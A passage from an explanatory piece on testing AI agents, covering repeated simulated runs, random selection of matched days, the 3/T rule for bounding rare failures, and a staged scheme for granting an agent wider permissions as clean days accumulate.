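One technique the robot researchers used would also suit agents well. A robot may succeed or fail by chance from the same starting position, so the researchers ran each simulated version 20 times with slightly different positions and averaged the scores. If a tester of agents likewise runs each rebuilt day 20 times and uses the share of failures instead of a single 0 or 1, chance will account for less of the disagreement between simulated and real results, and no extra real days are needed.

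The matched days also need to be chosen at random. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which applies the same correction to robots, draws one random sample of environments and randomly picks some of them for real trials. If a tester of agents instead picked the days that are easiest to rebuild, such as those with no phone calls or meetings, the correction would apply only to days like those. The simulated days also have to represent the same mix of work as the matched ones, so if the tester simulated extra emergencies, the results need weighting before the correction is applied.

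Simulated days can't rule out rare failures that occur only in the field. If the agent passes all 100 matched days both in the field and in simulation, the correction is zero, but by the 3/*T* rule, such failures could still affect up to 3% of days. Running more simulated days can't lower that figure, because those failures don't occur in the simulation.

### Giving the agent more authority in stages

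No single kind of test is enough, so a developer can let an agent do more as the evidence accumulates. The tests below start with those that are harmless and need few resources.

| Stage | What a good result can justify | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario battery | Choosing between versions and rejecting bad ones | How often the agent fails outside the simulation |
| Replay of the customer's logs | Connecting the agent to that customer's live data | How people would react to it |
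| Running beside a person, without power to act | Letting it take small, reversible actions | What happens after its own actions change the day |
| Limited release | Wider permissions, a step at a time | Failures too rare or too slow for the number and length of the trials |
| Adding each incident to the battery | Releasing a repaired version to the same limited group | Whether the next incident will be similar |

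Replaying a customer's logs tests the agent on that customer's real volume of work, even if the largest mailbox holds 80,000 messages. The tester can also count how often each kind of day occurs in the logs, which is needed to set the weights in importance sampling. Because recorded colleagues can't answer the agent, it is best to grade one decision at a time and return to the recording after each.

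In the third stage, the agent receives live messages and drafts what it would do, while a person does the actual job. This stage runs in real time, so logins expire and services go down unplanned. The tester can also rebuild some of these days in simulation to get matched days without risking harm. The field result for these days is whether the agent *proposed* something wrong, so the simulated grade has to count proposals too.

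This stage is limited because the day's events follow from the person's decisions, not the agent's. If the agent would have promised a client delivery on Friday and the person promised Monday, the tester sees the agent's bad proposal but not the client's angry call on Saturday. Someone also has to judge each disagreement between the agent and the person, since the person may have been wrong.

In the limited release, the agent acts for a few customers with narrow permissions. The 3/*T* rule can help decide how narrow. If the permissions cap the loss on any one day, then after *T* clean days

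average daily loss ≤ (3/*T*) × largest possible loss in a day,

with 95% confidence. After 100 clean days with a limit of $200, the average loss is at most $6 a day. To raise the limit to $2,000 without raising that figure, the developer needs 1,000 clean days, for example from 20 customers over 50 days. Those 1,000 days would still say nothing about an agent's third month. The calculation also covers only harm that a limit can cap. A leaked secret has no obvious maximum cost, so permission to read confidential files needs a separate decision.

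When an incident happens, the tester should first rebuild it as a simulated scenario and run the version of the agent that failed. If that version passes every time, the scenario lacks whatever caused the failure, and a pass by the repaired version would be little evidence that the repair worked. Once the scenario reproduces the failure, adding variants with different names, amounts and wording can help catch a repair that handles only the original case. The tester should keep these scenarios out of the set used to estimate the failure rate. Otherwise, the estimate would rise with each added incident, even if the agent hadn't changed.

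Strictly, each new version restarts the count of clean days, because the earlier days tested the old version. New versions arrive every few months, so a customer who always uses the latest model may never collect 300 real days with any of them. Repeating the battery and the replays takes only days. The correction from the old version's matched days may partly carry over, since the simulation still has the same gaps. If the old version failed 2 percentage points more often in the field than in simulation, and the new one fails on 5% of simulated days, 7% is a sensible first guess for its failure rate in the field. But the simulation may miss more of the new version's failures, so the new version needs some matched days of its own.

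Kalra and Paddock proposed a similar approach to regulating self-driving cars, with pilot studies to gather evidence, scheduled safety reviews, and requirements that change as the evidence comes in. A company can do this for its own agents by writing down, before the release starts, how many days without an incident an agent needs to gain each new permission and which incidents will make it lose that permission.
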